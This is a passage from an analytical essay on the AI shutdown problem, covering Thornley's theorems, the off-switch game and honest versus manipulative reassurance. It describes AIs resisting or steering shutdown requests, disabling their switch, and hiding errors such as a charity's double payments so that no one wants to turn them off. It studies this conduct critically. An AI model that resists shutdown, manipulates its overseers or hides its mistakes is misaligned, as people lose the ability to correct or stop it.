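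An AI that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. This holds if the AI meets some modest conditions, such as thinking at least one step ahead and preferring a better chance of what it prefers. It must also care about manipulation only for what it leads to.

The second theorem suggests that useful AIs will often have such a preference. For example, an AI might have the job of discovering facts and prefer finding more of them to finding fewer. It could have a short run or a long one and find from 0 to 5 facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If its preferences are consistent and it can rank any two outcomes, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has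 a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

According to the third theorem, an AI patient enough to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also accept a loss now to influence the button later. A more patient AI will give up more. Giving up 1 for reassurance in the first example is such a trade.

An AI that never influences the button must break at least one of the theorems' conditions. Developers could try to train it to dislike manipulating the button, but Thornley doubts they could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. Such confidence is hard to get because the same reassuring sentence can be helpful on one occasion and manipulative on another. Thornley is exploring AIs that don't rank every pair of outcomes and have no preference between runs of different lengths. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects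 that such an AI would be much less useful because it would pass up harmless chances to keep doing good work.

### The off-switch game

All these proposals treat a request as an event the AI should be neutral about. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats it as information the AI can use. A robot aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how good its plan would be for her. It can go ahead without her, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

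Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she knows whether the plan is good for her, she allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6. Reassuring her until she would agree to anything would be worth only 2, the same as ignoring her, because her agreement would no longer depend on whether the plan was good. This robot therefore has a reason, which an indifferent robot lacks, to leave her free to object and to tell her what she would be objecting to.

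The result depends on several assumptions. The robot must aim at her good, and Hudson calls getting it to do so a difficult open problem. It must also be unsure what her good is, and asking her must have little downside. She must understand the plan and choose reasonably well. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than going ahead only if she errs less than 40% of the time. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

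Confidence makes the robot much less tolerant of human mistakes. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so it will bypass anyone it expects to err more than 1% of the time, and few people are that reliable. An overconfident AI that means well could then see talking people out of their objections as a kindness.

The human is also the robot's only source of information in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there were others, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues raise a related worry about an AI that is unsure how to maximise people's inner satisfaction but does not question that goal. It might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who wanted to switch it off to stop it drugging them.

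### When an AI should encourage a request

Thorstad thinks researchers have defined the shutdown problem too broadly for the arguments they use it in. If the worry is that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, what matters is how it behaves when its actions would lead to one. Then the AI should shut down if people ask and not try to prevent them from asking. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently.

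This version drops the ban on causing requests. Thorstad doesn't assume that it is bad for an AI to encourage people to shut it down when it would otherwise cause a catastrophe. That seems right, for smaller harms too. If an AI discovers that it has been giving patients the wrong doses, it should say so, though this will almost certainly lead someone to turn it off. The ban does guard against manipulation. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) discusses AIs whose goal is to be shut down, which might manipulate people into doing it, though the paper argues that this problem is not so serious. But a rule against manipulating people into making a request would address the problem without discouraging the AI from reporting its mistakes.

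Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out how a request changes the situation. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop changes an AI's situation too, because it is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and an AI that cares about people's preferences has a further reason to obey it.

This reply works best once somebody has made a request. An AI that keeps people from worrying never gets the evidence their worry would have provided. Thorstad could answer that an AI that cared about people's preferences would also care about what they would request if they knew more, but that requires it to care about more than what people actually say. Thorstad's definition is also too narrow to serve as a general standard. An AI that talked its users out of cancelling it while it wasted their money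 would satisfy every condition, because there was no prospect of catastrophe.

### Honest reassurance

It would be absurd to forbid an AI from reassuring people. Suppose Priya runs a small charity and uses an AI to pay its suppliers. After reading about a data leak, she considers asking the AI to shut down. It shows her records proving that it never had access to donors' details, and she stops worrying. The AI has probably prevented a shutdown request, but it did so by giving her true and relevant information, as Betty did when she told Andy about tea.

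Now suppose the AI also knows that it has been paying one supplier twice. Priya hasn't asked about this, and whenever she seems uneasy, the AI tells her how many hours it has saved her that month. This is true, but it keeps her from forming the wish to shut the AI down, which she would have formed if she had known about the double payments. The first reassurance brought her closer to the view she would hold with all the facts, while this one kept her away from it. Whether a reassurance brings her closer to that view seems a better test than whether the AI lied or whether it obeyed her requests.

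Carey and Everitt's standard goes some way towards this. Besides obeying, the AI must ensure that the human is "vigilant", meaning that she requests a shutdown whenever, given the information she has, she would be worse off letting it continue than stopping it. The AI must also be "cautious", meaning that shutting it down wouldn't leave her below an acceptable level of well-being. Without caution, an AI could avoid shutdown requests by making itself indispensable. For example, if nobody at the charity remembers how to pay a supplier, Priya may be right not to want the AI turned off, and it can honestly tell her so.

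But vigilance depends on what the human knows. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −4 to Priya, and only the AI knows which. If the AI says nothing, the plan is worth 3 to her on average, so she can let it proceed and still count as vigilant. If the AI tells her, she stops the plan when it is bad, and her average rises to 5. The AI's silence meets the standard but leaves her 2 worse off on average. A duty to inform people therefore has to require more than vigilance does.

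The duty can't require the AI to report everything. A daily list of trivial errors would soon go unread, or might frighten Priya into giving up a useful tool. A reasonable rule would be for the AI to tell her anything with a real chance of changing her mind about letting it continue, early enough for her to act, and to make sure she knows how to stop it. The AI shouldn't keep quiet just because it predicts she would let it continue. Its prediction may be wrong, and asking her would usually take little effort.

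Priya almost certainly already wants to hear about serious mistakes, even if she has never thought about double payments. By hiding them, the AI overrides that desire in order to prevent another from forming. She can also relax the AI's duty to tell her. If she tells it not to bother her with errors under £50, it may keep quiet about a single £40 overpayment, but she presumably didn't mean it to stay silent about a hundred of them to the same supplier.
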